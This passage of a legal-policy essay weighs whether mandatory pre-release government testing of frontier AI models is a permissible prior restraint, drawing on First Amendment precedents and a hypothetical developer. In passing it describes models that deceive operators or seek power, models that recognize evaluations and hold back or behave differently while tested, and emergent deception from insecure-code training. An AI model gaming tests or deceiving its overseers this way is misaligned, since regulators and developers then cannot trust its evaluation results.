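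A licensing requirement can also be unconstitutional because it doesn't limit the discretion of the official who grants the license. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on city sidewalks and add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable." The *Plain Dealer*, Cleveland's daily newspaper, sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, four to three. A mayor with that much discretion could punish a paper for its editorials and give some other reason, and a paper that knew this might soften its editorials. The city said the mayor would act in good faith, but the Court required limits in the law itself, a binding interpretation of it, or well-established practice. The Court also distinguished licenses closely tied to expression from ordinary ones such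 as building permits, which rarely give officials much chance to censor.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required fewer safeguards for park permits. Chicago's Park District required a permit for any event with more than 50 people, and it had turned down some applications from a group that held rallies to legalize marijuana. The group argued that the district should have to go to court whenever it refused a permit. The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the full *Freedman* procedure was unnecessary because officials considered things like park damage and conflicting bookings, not what the speakers planned to say. The rules still had to have adequate standards and allow effective court review, and the Court found that Chicago's did. The district had 14 days to decide, could extend that by another 14, and had to explain a refusal in writing.

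Dallas required licenses for sexually oriented businesses, with inspections that could go on indefinitely. The Court found the scheme unconstitutional in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lead opinion took a middle position, requiring a deadline and prompt court review but not requiring the city to start the lawsuit. She reasoned that a business that needs a license to open has plenty of reason to sue. Tamarack has the same incentive because it has spent a fortune on its model.

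### Whether a capability test judges content

A test of whether Tamarack's model can break into a computer doesn't fit neatly with either the film board or the park district.

The government would argue that NSA testers put the model on a simulated network and count how many machines it takes over, whatever the model says about politics. It would compare this to checking the size of a rally before issuing a permit, rather than reviewing a film for obscenity. Under *Thomas*, the government would then need only clear standards and a way to challenge its decisions in court.

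Tamarack would reply that the park district decided when and where a rally could happen and never considered what anyone would say there. The NSA would decide whether a model could be released at all, based on what the model can write.

Mark and Scher expect an approval system to include both content-neutral and content-based rules. They think there is a real chance that a court would treat mandatory tests as content-based, since testing a language model mostly involves reading text. That risk is particularly high for the American AI Security Act because its reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Unlike an exploit, instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen do nothing until a person reads and follows them. Mark and Scher regard such instructions as speech and think a rule against them would have to survive strict scrutiny. So a court could apply *Thomas*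 to the cyber tests and *Freedman* to the biological ones, even though both are part of the same 30-day review.

A law limited to working exploits would have a decent chance of counting as content-neutral. The NSA's recommendations are harder to defend. If the agency tells Tamarack to stop its model from explaining software flaws in plain English, it is regulating the content of the model's output, even if the test was neutral. Because release under the Act generally depends on those recommendations, Congress would be unwise to rely on *Thomas*.

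### The argument that model approval can survive

Mark and Scher argue that Congress could require approval before a company releases a model's weights or sells access to it, even if the First Amendment protects models. They classify such a requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. The system might not need all of those safeguards if a court found it content-neutral.

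Their main reason is that safety tests target conduct. Testers look for models that seek power, deceive their operators or have advanced abilities that could help an attacker. Mark and Scher contrast this with real censorship of a model, citing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. They also note that American courts have often upheld rules about software without denying that code can be speech. One of their cases, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), is close to licensing because it concerned a company that had not registered with the regulator and sold a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. Customers were supposed to follow the program's signals mechanically, and the Second Circuit held that selling it for that purpose was not protected speech. That reasoning applies much better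 to an exploit than to an essay, which it hardly fits at all.

The paper acknowledges the objections. Models produce text both when they chat and when they act, so it is hard to separate their speech from their conduct. A mandatory test can also change parts of a model's behavior that it doesn't measure. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. If Tamarack retrained its model to pass a cyber test, it might unintentionally change the model's answers on other subjects in ways nobody could fully predict. Mark and Scher think developers could probably limit such side effects once they understood models better.

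A more serious problem is the burden of proof. Mark and Scher's examples of approval include the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made the same comparison in May, saying that future models might be released only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," as quoted in a Politico newsletter that Encode, an AI policy group, posted on its website. *Freedman* instead puts the burden on the government. The exhibitor did not have to prove that his film was harmless, and under the same rule Tamarack would not have to prove that its model is. If *Freedman* applies, an American approval system for models could copy the FDA's tests but not its presumption that a product is unsafe until its maker proves otherwise.

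Even if it follows proper procedures, the government still needs a reason to refuse permission. Maryland's film censors were mainly looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, so a judge knew what they had to prove. No court has said how dangerous the exploits a model can write must be before the government may block its release, which would also hold back its essays and other output.

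Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, and proposes building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them regardless. This seems like good advice, mostly because leaving the protections out risks much more than including them. Deadlines and court review would mean some extra work for the agency if weights turn out to be unprotected. But if Congress leaves them out and weights turn out to be speech, a court may strike down the licensing system after agencies and companies have spent years building around it, possibly just when a dangerous model is waiting for review. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

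The protections have drawbacks. A fixed deadline will sometimes expire before the testers understand the model, and a judge who has to rule in two weeks may have trouble following classified evidence about software flaws.

### The argument that permission itself is the problem

Some critics would object even if the procedures were better. They start from the premise that AI output is speech and not conduct, a position Barthold (2026) defends in *AI and the First Amendment*. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* adds that developers' choices about that output are also protected. If both are right, the NSA would be reviewing a company's editorial decisions before the public could see the result. England required printers to get a license until 1695, and American courts have long treated the First Amendment as a rejection of that system above all. These critics conclude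 that a law recreating it for a new medium should be presumptively void, whatever deadlines the law sets.

The best precedent for this view is *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton*, decided a few months after *Thomas*. The Ohio village required a permit to go door to door promoting a cause. Although the permit was free and easy to get, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down the requirement as applied to religious and political visitors. The Court was troubled by the idea that citizens must tell the government before they speak to their neighbors.

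Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a milder version of the argument in the newsletter posted by Encode. He notes that American law has generally let people release computing products and dealt with harm afterward, and suggests that government approval of models could violate the rule against prior restraints. But he thinks regulators could probably write some kinds of safety rules without raising speech problems. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* focuses more on how officials could misuse the power. It argues that no statute confines them to the riskiest uses of AI, so this administration or a later one could punish a company for a model it considered "too woke" or biased.

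Critics who say that any permission rule is void go further than the cases do. The film distributor Times Film made nearly the same argument when it paid Chicago's license fee for *Don Juan* but refused to show the film to the censors, claiming that a city could never demand to see a film first. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1961, five to four. Four years later, *Freedman* made licensing much harder but didn't overrule that decision, and Maryland's board survived until 1981. A presumption against a law also means that the government has to justify it, which it may still be able to do. Still, the film cases are old, and they concerned boards looking for material that had no protection. Today's Supreme Court might well be less tolerant of a board that reviewed a whole medium, so the critics may be right about where the law is heading even if they overstate how far it has gone.

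### The American AI Security Act on Tamarack's calendar

If the Act is in force and Tamarack submits its model on December 31, day 30 is January 30 and day 60 is March 1. MeriTalk reports the deadlines, the link between release and the NSA's recommendations, and the developer's right to deploy if the government doesn't finish in time. The table assumes that neither the Act nor Commerce's regulations add anything about extensions, the scope of recommendations or lawsuits. If they do, some of the cures in the table may already exist. The table also assumes that a court treats the outputs as speech and applies *Freedman* in full.

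| Date | What happens | Result | Amendment that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 (day 0) | Tamarack submits the model | Passes | Start the clock on delivery, with two days to report missing files |
| January 30 (day 30) | The NSA approves the model | Probably passes | None needed |
| January 30 (day 30) | The NSA takes another 30 days without giving a reason | Fails | Allow an extension only on listed grounds, in writing |
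| February 28 (day 59) | The NSA recommends changes of its own choosing | Fails | Limit recommendations to dangers defined by a published standard |
| March 1 (day 60) | Tamarack refuses, and the launch is blocked | Fails | Make the government sue within seven days and prove its case, with a ruling 14 days later |
| March 1 (day 60) | The NSA has not finished | Passes | State that an incomplete review doesn't count as finished |

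The submission requirement itself should survive a court challenge, because the *Don Juan* case allows the government to impose one. But Tamarack wouldn't have to wait until December 31 to challenge the Act. Under *Lakewood*, a speaker who objects to an official's unlimited discretion can sue without first applying for a license.

A judge would probably accept the first 30 days if the agency used them for testing. That is longer than the 14 days Chicago's park officials got, but testing a frontier model takes longer than checking a park's bookings.

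Sixty days is much riskier. It is longer than the 50 to 57 days for film review that the Supreme Court rejected in 1968, and the government still wouldn't have gone to court by the end of it. Congress could argue that testing a model takes longer than watching a two-hour film. It would have a better argument if the NSA could extend a review only for a specific reason, such as a developer's failure to provide a working copy or a worrying result that needed a second test. Letting the agency extend a review for any reason would also let it delay a company it dislikes.

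The rule for a missed deadline is the best part of the Act. In many licensing systems an agency can block an applicant by doing nothing, which was the problem in Dallas. Under the Act, if the review isn't finished by March 1, Tamarack can launch. But a hasty list of recommendations issued on February 28 might count as a finished review.

Suppose that list includes a demand that Tamarack make its model refuse any question about an unrepaired software flaw. Tamarack rejects the demand because many of its customers are security companies that need those answers. The Act's reviews are supposed to examine serious cyber threats and certain weapons, but that limits what the NSA looks for, not necessarily what it can demand afterward. If the NSA can recommend anything and release depends on compliance, its power resembles the Lakewood mayor's power to add whatever terms he found reasonable.

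Commerce could fix this by regulation, since *Lakewood* accepts limits in a binding interpretation of the law, but developers would have to be able to read the standard. The fix would fail if the government disclosed as little about the rules as it has about the current voluntary framework. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it isn't publicly clear even which models that framework covers. The government could keep individual test questions secret and still publish what counts as failing, for example taking over a defended network of a stated size without human help.

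Even if the Act has no provision on court review, Tamarack could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. The government might argue that the NSA's recommendation is only advice, but in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because another agency could hardly ignore it. Tamarack likewise can't ignore the NSA's recommendation if it wants to launch.

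If *Thomas* applies, that lawsuit may be all the court review the Constitution requires. If *Freedman* applies, it isn't enough, because Tamarack would have to start the case, the judge would have no deadline, and courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. If Tamarack filed on March 3, it might get a preliminary ruling in late April and a decision on appeal the following winter, when its model would no longer be at the frontier. Under the amendment in the table, the government would have to file by March 8, and the judge would rule by March 22. Tamarack would lose three weeks if it was right, and the government would have a court order based on evidence about one model, as it had in *Progressive*, if the government was right.

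If Tamarack agrees to retrain its model as the NSA recommends, the change may count under the Act as a substantial modification that needs another 30 or 60 days of review, after which the agency could recommend something else. Adding a sentence to the Act saying that carrying out a recommendation doesn't start a new review period would fix this. The NSA would still want time to check that the change worked, and a week might be reasonable.

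### Testing that doesn't hold up the launch

Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring the test without letting the government block the release. Under Senator Warner's bill, Tamarack would have to give the NSA access by February 8 but could launch on March 1 whatever the testers found. No official could refuse permission, so *Lakewood* would matter much less, and the government would have no refusal to defend in court.

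The 21 days are still a delay. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down a rule in Dearborn, Michigan, that required 30 days' notice for a march, partly because people often want to march in response to events that have just happened. A frontier model takes months to prepare, so its developer can usually give three weeks' notice without losing anything. Congress could also remove the delay by letting a company launch during the test if it gave the government access as soon as the model was ready.

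In the newsletter posted by Encode, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, prefers early access to a government veto. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, CISA could have helped utilities and other infrastructure companies prepare, without needing the power to block the model. Toner also argues that many of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally. Making release harder wouldn't reduce those risks, and it would lengthen the time when only the developer could examine the model. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, warns that approval would create "a false sense of security," because a laboratory can't reproduce all the ways people will use a general-purpose model.

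If testers find on February 25 that Tamarack's model can shut down a power grid, they can tell the company, warn the grid operators and publish their findings, but Tamarack might launch anyway. That matters most for open models, since nobody can recall published weights. If testers can't stop the release of an open model, their test does little more than warn the public.

One bill would require developers to test frontier models and accept independent assessments, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian account of reporting by Reuters and Politico. An assessor who found an immediate danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no official could suspend it alone. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from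 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. It would also have to threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or injury to more than 50 people.

This comes much closer to *Freedman* than the American AI Security Act does. The government could not block a release until a judge agreed with its objection, and a developer with a harmless model would never need permission. But the word "imminent" could cause trouble, because a test can show that a model is able to attack a power grid but can seldom show, before release, that somebody is about to use it that way. A judge who read the word strictly might refuse to stop the publication of weights that nobody could later recall. Congress could let the judge consider whether the harm would be reversible, and could allow a short hold, perhaps ten days, while the two sides argued the case.

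## Whether cyber risk justifies the burden on speech

Suppose a law makes Tamarack submit its model and wait 30 days before releasing it, while officials test whether it can break into computers. If a court decides that the wait burdens speech, fair procedures alone won't be enough to uphold the law. The government must also show that preventing cyberattacks justifies holding back everything else the model can write. How much the government has to show depends largely on whether the court thinks the law regulates what the model does or the speech it produces.

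### A burned draft card

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card at a South Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. Destroying a draft card was a federal crime, and in 1968 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion, excerpted in WashU's *United States v. O’Brien*, assumed that burning the card was partly speech. But O'Brien had also destroyed a document the government needed, and Warren held that a law may regulate the part of an act that isn't speech if it meets four conditions. The law must be within the government's powers, serve an important interest, have a purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

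Warren gave administrative reasons for keeping draft cards intact. A card proved that its holder had registered, listed the address of his draft board and carried a reminder to report any change of address. A man who burned his card alone in his kitchen would have caused the draft board the same trouble as O'Brien did. Warren therefore concluded that the law punished O'Brien only for the "noncommunicative impact" of his act.

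A law's purpose often determines which test a court applies. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had burned an American flag at a protest in Dallas. Teaching American History's *Texas v. Johnson* explains that O'Brien's lenient test applies only if the state's rule isn't related to expression. Texas wanted to protect the flag as a symbol, so it objected to what burning it expressed.

O'Brien's case is a slightly awkward model for neutral lawmaking. According to the encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, the record in Congress showed clearly that the law was aimed at antiwar protest, but the Court upheld it eight to one. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also notes that the Supreme Court has reviewed laws that burden speech only incidentally under different standards, sometimes intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test closer to rational-basis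 review.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder for governments to defend a restriction on speech by calling it a regulation of conduct. Colorado had defended its ban on therapists trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity as a rule about medical treatment. But in talk therapy the treatment consists of words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote that a law regulating the content of speech can't escape searching review "just because it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct." Only one justice dissented. Congress therefore couldn't avoid that review just by calling a testing mandate a product safety law.

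### TikTok and the government's predictions

In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's U.S. operation or lose the services that kept it running there. Nobody disputed that a sale within the allowed 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the law amounted to a ban on an app with 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing argument.

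The Court wasn't sure that a law about who owns a company raised a First Amendment issue, but it assumed it did and applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress had singled out TikTok because a foreign adversary could control it, not because of anything its users posted. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' locations, contacts and messages, a goal unrelated to the content of the videos. The Court also noted that TikTok couldn't avoid the law by changing what appeared on the app.

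The justices deferred heavily to the government's view of the danger. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because it had better ways to spy. The Court held that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long record of collecting data on Americans, and didn't require evidence that China had ever used TikTok to do so. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as limits on data sharing, but intermediate scrutiny didn't require Congress to choose one of them.

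A government lawyer defending a testing mandate would cite the TikTok ruling to argue that if Congress could act before China misused TikTok's data, it could presumably act before someone used a frontier model to shut down a power grid.

But the U.S. Supreme Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its TikTok ruling and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. Tamarack is an American company with no foreign owner. The Court also relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote separately, welcomed that because TikTok hadn't been able to see or answer the secret evidence. The government might struggle to defend a mandate if its main evidence was a classified NSA benchmark.

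Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it because he found the government's interest compelling and the alternatives inadequate. The government had spent years negotiating with TikTok before Congress acted. The lower court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. So strict scrutiny doesn't always defeat a national security law, though both opinions depended on a detailed record about one company.

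### Legal training for terrorist groups

The Supreme Court upheld a national security law under strict scrutiny in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The law made it a crime to give training or expert advice to groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. A human rights group wanted to teach two of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, to use international law and petition the United Nations.

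In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government argued that the challenged law regulated conduct and should be judged under the lenient *O'Brien* test. The justices unanimously disagreed (Cole 2013). The opinion, excerpted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, explains that whether the law applied depended on what the plaintiffs said. It was a crime to teach a "specific skill" but not to share general knowledge.

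Yet the government won, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a group could use peace talks to buy time for new attacks, and he deferred to Congress and the State Department's judgment that any support for these groups furthered terrorism. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the government had offered no specific evidence that teaching these groups to petition the United Nations would further terrorism. Roberts replied that requiring hard proof would be dangerous, because officials trying to prevent attacks often have to rely on "informed judgment."

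Tamarack and the government could both use *Humanitarian Law Project*. The ability to break into a computer sounds very much like a specific skill, which helps Tamarack argue that a test for it is content-based. The government could answer that the test should be upheld even so, because judges must respect its predictions about security. But the law in that case covered only help given to terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and anyone could still speak independently in support of those groups. A 30-day wait would keep Tamarack's model from every customer, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with terrorism.

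The government might avoid scrutiny altogether by arguing that exploits are speech integral to criminal conduct, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. In the leading case, from 1949, union members picketed a Missouri ice company to make it agree to stop selling to nonunion peddlers. That agreement would have broken a state antitrust law, so the state could stop the picketing. The words that form a criminal conspiracy are another example of such unprotected speech.

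Salib and his co-authors suggest in Lawfare that the most hazardous AI capabilities would almost certainly fall within this exception or the rule about helping terrorists. The exception fits a customer who gets an exploit from Tamarack's model and uses it to rob a bank, but it fits the unreleased model badly, because nobody has yet planned a crime with it and security companies use exploits lawfully to test their own systems. Congress also couldn't make it a crime to release a model without approval and then call the release integral to that crime, since the exception requires a separate offense. *Humanitarian Law Project* doesn't help here, because the government made a similar argument only in passing and the Court declined in a footnote to consider it (reproduced in Gurulé's *U.S. Supreme Court*, 2010).

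### What an age check has to do with a model test

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the ruling on Texas pornography sites, gives the government another argument for intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court reasoned that because a state may keep such material from minors, it may also check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them is incidental, like the burden on O'Brien. By analogy, a government that may ban computer break-ins might also be allowed to check whether a product can carry them out.

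The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* supports a broad reading of *Paxton*. It points out that Justice Clarence Thomas relied on a general principle from the *Federalist Papers*, that a power to do something includes whatever is necessary to do it. But Thomas was discussing speech that the state could already withhold from some people. That does not describe Tamarack's essays, and it probably does not describe an exploit that a security company wants for testing its own network. The burden in *Paxton* is also much lighter, since an adult in Texas can show identification and see the material right away, while no customer can get Tamarack's model before March 1.

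### Testing for exploits and testing for politics

Suppose Congress writes two tests. In the first, officials give Tamarack's model 100 known software flaws and use whatever code it writes to attack a test server. A program records a success each time the code opens a secret file. A model with more than 30 successes can't be released yet, and Tamarack's has 41.

In the second test, 1,000 volunteers read the model's essays about a ballot measure, and a panel rates its answers about politicians for bias. The model's release is delayed if the essays move average support for the measure by more than five points, or if the panel decides the answers favor one party.

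If the model filled its exploits with comments praising the governor and then replaced the praise with insults, it would still score 41, because comments don't affect what code does. That is strong evidence that the first test measures a noncommunicative effect. The government could rely on Salib and his co-authors' comparison to a ban on outdoor burning in a dry year. Such a ban is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies, because it covers every fire regardless of its message.

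If the model rewrites its political essays, its score on the second test, which covers persuasion and bias, may change completely. The supposed harm occurs only because people read the essays and change their minds. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* objects that limits on AI output assume citizens can't think for themselves. That objection closely fits the persuasion test but has little to do with the exploit test. The bias test is even harder to defend, because officials would have to decide what a neutral answer about a politician looks like. A court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to both the persuasion and bias tests and strike them down.

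Tamarack could still argue that the exploit test judges its model by the content of its output. The model's answers are text, and the government has chosen one subject on which good answers count against the model. *TikTok* repeats an earlier statement that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose, and cites *Humanitarian Law Project* as an example. Tamarack's best point may be that TikTok couldn't avoid the law by changing its content, while Tamarack can lower its score only by changing what the model writes.

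The government has a decent reply to most of these arguments. An exploit can work on a server without a person understanding it, whereas the terrorist groups had to understand a lesson before they could use it. A rule is also not necessarily content-based just because an official has to read words to apply it. In 2022 the Supreme Court treated an Austin, Texas, rule as content-neutral even though it applied only to signs advertising something located elsewhere, and an inspector had to read a sign to know whether it did.

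The objection that the test would force changes to the model's output is harder to answer, especially if the model can pass only if it stops explaining software flaws in plain English. Congress would therefore have the best chance of keeping the test content-neutral if the test counted only working code and didn't penalize explanations.

Congress should also keep the two tests out of the same bill. In the TikTok case, the government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. That reason arguably concerned content, but the Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Gorsuch was glad the Court hadn't endorsed the second reason, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" If the sponsors of a cyber testing bill focused their speeches on political bias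 in chatbots, a court might doubt that Congress would have passed it just to prevent hacking.

The Cato Institute similarly recommends that AI safety standards be content-neutral and limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. It fears that developers will otherwise be overly cautious and narrow the range of lawful content their models can produce.

### What the evidence on Mythos Preview would prove

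The government would still need evidence that frontier models make cyberattacks worse. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because many people have studied it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each of two abilities.

The first is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch combined about 15 sets of cyber tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, but even three months is a real jump. People who had thought the model no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

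The second ability is finding the flaws, and the practical gain there is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 major organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

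In court, the first finding would support a government claim that a single new model can give attackers an ability they didn't have the month before. The second would help Tamarack argue that officials should have to compare a new model with what is already available. A model that finds 500 flaws is much less alarming if last year's model finds 480 of them for the same money. Informed people can disagree about how large the overall advance is. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, made an alarmed video about Mythos Preview and later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

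A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model will cause harm. In ExploitGym, one of the test sets in Epoch's index, testers describe each flaw to the model and switch off standard security protections. A real attacker may have to find the flaw, get past those protections and avoid being noticed, perhaps using a model whose safeguards block its requests. Skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though a few weeks without a catastrophe can't rule out a later attack.

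Better evidence of real harm came from the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models combined several previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's live servers, which were not built as a test. A court could hardly call the danger speculative after that, though a waiting period before public release wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

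The tests are another weak point. In a critique of one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that even cyber capability lacks agreed evaluation methods. If one laboratory reports 41 successes for a model and another reports 22 for the same model, a limit of 30 successes will seem arbitrary unless Congress or the agency explains which method counts and why.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested, and could then hold back or behave more cautiously than they would with a customer. Researchers look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, which may mention a suspected test. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi questions whether such mentions are becoming less common. Even if they are, that would be weak evidence that models recognize tests less often, because a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

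This makes a low score less reassuring but doesn't weaken a high one. If the model opens the secret file 41 times, it can plainly do so, whether or not it recognized the test, but if it never opens the file, officials can't be sure that it lacks the ability. A mandate might therefore delay some models and still miss a dangerous one. It would probably still survive intermediate scrutiny, since a law only has to serve its purpose better than having no law. The problem would be worse for a test of political bias, because a model that recognized the test could give balanced answers until it was over.

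### Whether something milder would work

Milder alternatives matter most under strict scrutiny, but even under intermediate scrutiny Tamarack could use them to argue that a 30-day wait burdens far more speech than necessary.

Hacking is already a crime, so Tamarack could argue that the government should prosecute hackers instead of regulating models. But prosecution comes only after the damage and does little to deter foreign intelligence services. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point about TikTok, noting that Chinese agents wouldn't fear American penalties.

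Stout would rather have AI companies police their own services. A company selling access can see who opens an account, how they pay and what they ask for, so it can often spot misuse long before a regulator could. This is a good argument for a company like Tamarack, but monitoring is imperfect. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Monitoring also doesn't address the misuse of models whose weights have been published.

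A staged release gives trusted defenders the model first, so they can repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which limited the model to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). But a compulsory version would still make the public wait, possibly for longer than 30 days, so it wouldn't obviously burden speech less.

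Congress could do better by letting Tamarack launch on time with its cyber abilities restricted. While the tests continued, the service would refuse requests for exploits, but customers could still get essays, translations and recipes. Some people would get around the restriction, so officials might reasonably insist on a full delay for a model that did extremely well in early cyber tests. Restricting the model this way wouldn't work if its weights were published, but for a paid service, the government would need a good explanation for delaying the other uses too.

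### When a rival model is already online

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Even skeptics rated it about equal to the best public models from early in the year, according to Stout. An American testing mandate wouldn't have delayed the release, and the government has few good ways to keep Americans from downloading the model. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict exports to the company, but it wouldn't stop Americans from copying the free weights. The main law on economic sanctions exempts informational materials.

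Tamarack would argue that delaying its model is pointless if criminals can use Kimi K3. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law's incomplete coverage isn't a serious problem in itself, because the Court said in TikTok's case that the government doesn't have to deal with a whole problem at once. It would matter much more under strict scrutiny, as a similar gap did in the case about Gilbert's sign code.

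Even under the easier test, the wait has to accomplish something. If Tamarack's model is six months ahead of anything people can download, a 30-day wait gives power companies time to fix flaws before attackers have a tool that good. The wait doesn't help them if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. Congress could solve much of this problem by covering only models that do clearly better on the cyber tests than the best downloadable model. The threshold would rise as open models improved, and fewer developers would have to wait.

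The government could also argue that delaying Tamarack's launch by a month might delay foreign copies of it. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 partly by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Rivals that copy American models this way can't start until they have access to them. The government would have to prove that the copying happens and that it matters, since a rival that develops the same abilities independently won't be delayed.

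### What years of voluntary testing prove

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials don't need coercive power because developers already submit models voluntarily. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would agree to share, a few weeks before release, any model that has significant new abilities.

Supporters of a mandate can use the same history. In *Paxton*, the Court noted that many pornography sites had checked ages for decades, and took this as evidence that the methods were legitimate and wouldn't drive adults away. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations could similarly show that officials can test models without ruining a developer's business or leaking its secrets.

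The history helps the government less on the question of need. Congress acted against TikTok after long negotiations had failed, and no comparable failure has occurred with the largest AI developers. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics partly because the state hadn't seriously tried milder measures that other places used. If Congress made testing compulsory while every important developer was cooperating, Tamarack would cite *McCullen* to argue that the government hadn't shown why voluntary testing was inadequate.

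Congress could answer, as Gottheimer does, that companies might stop cooperating. That prediction is sensible, and a court might defer to it under *TikTok*. But under strict scrutiny, the court would probably want an example, such as a developer that refused a test or launched a model despite a serious warning.

The record of voluntary testing also supports requiring developers to give the government access to their models much better than it supports requiring them to delay release. Because CAISI's agreements apparently impose no delay, they provide little evidence about how much a fixed 30-day wait would burden developers and their customers, or how many attacks it would prevent.

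## Official pressure to submit to voluntary testing

No American law requires developers to submit to testing, but officials can still ask them to. In 2026 officials asked companies to limit a launch and slow research, and in June a Commerce Department order took two models off the market. A developer that freely agrees to a request has no First Amendment claim, but if it agrees because an official threatened it, a court may treat the request much like a law.

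Suppose an official calls Tamarack on February 20 and asks it to delay its launch for a month so that CAISI can run more tests, and Tamarack agrees. A judge would have no statute to interpret, so any lawsuit would depend on what the official said and what Tamarack had reason to fear.

### Requests that courts treat as threats

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. The commission couldn't ban a book or punish anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices, and a police officer usually visited afterward to ask what the firm had done about the listed books. Silverstein stopped filling orders for them and returned its unsold copies.

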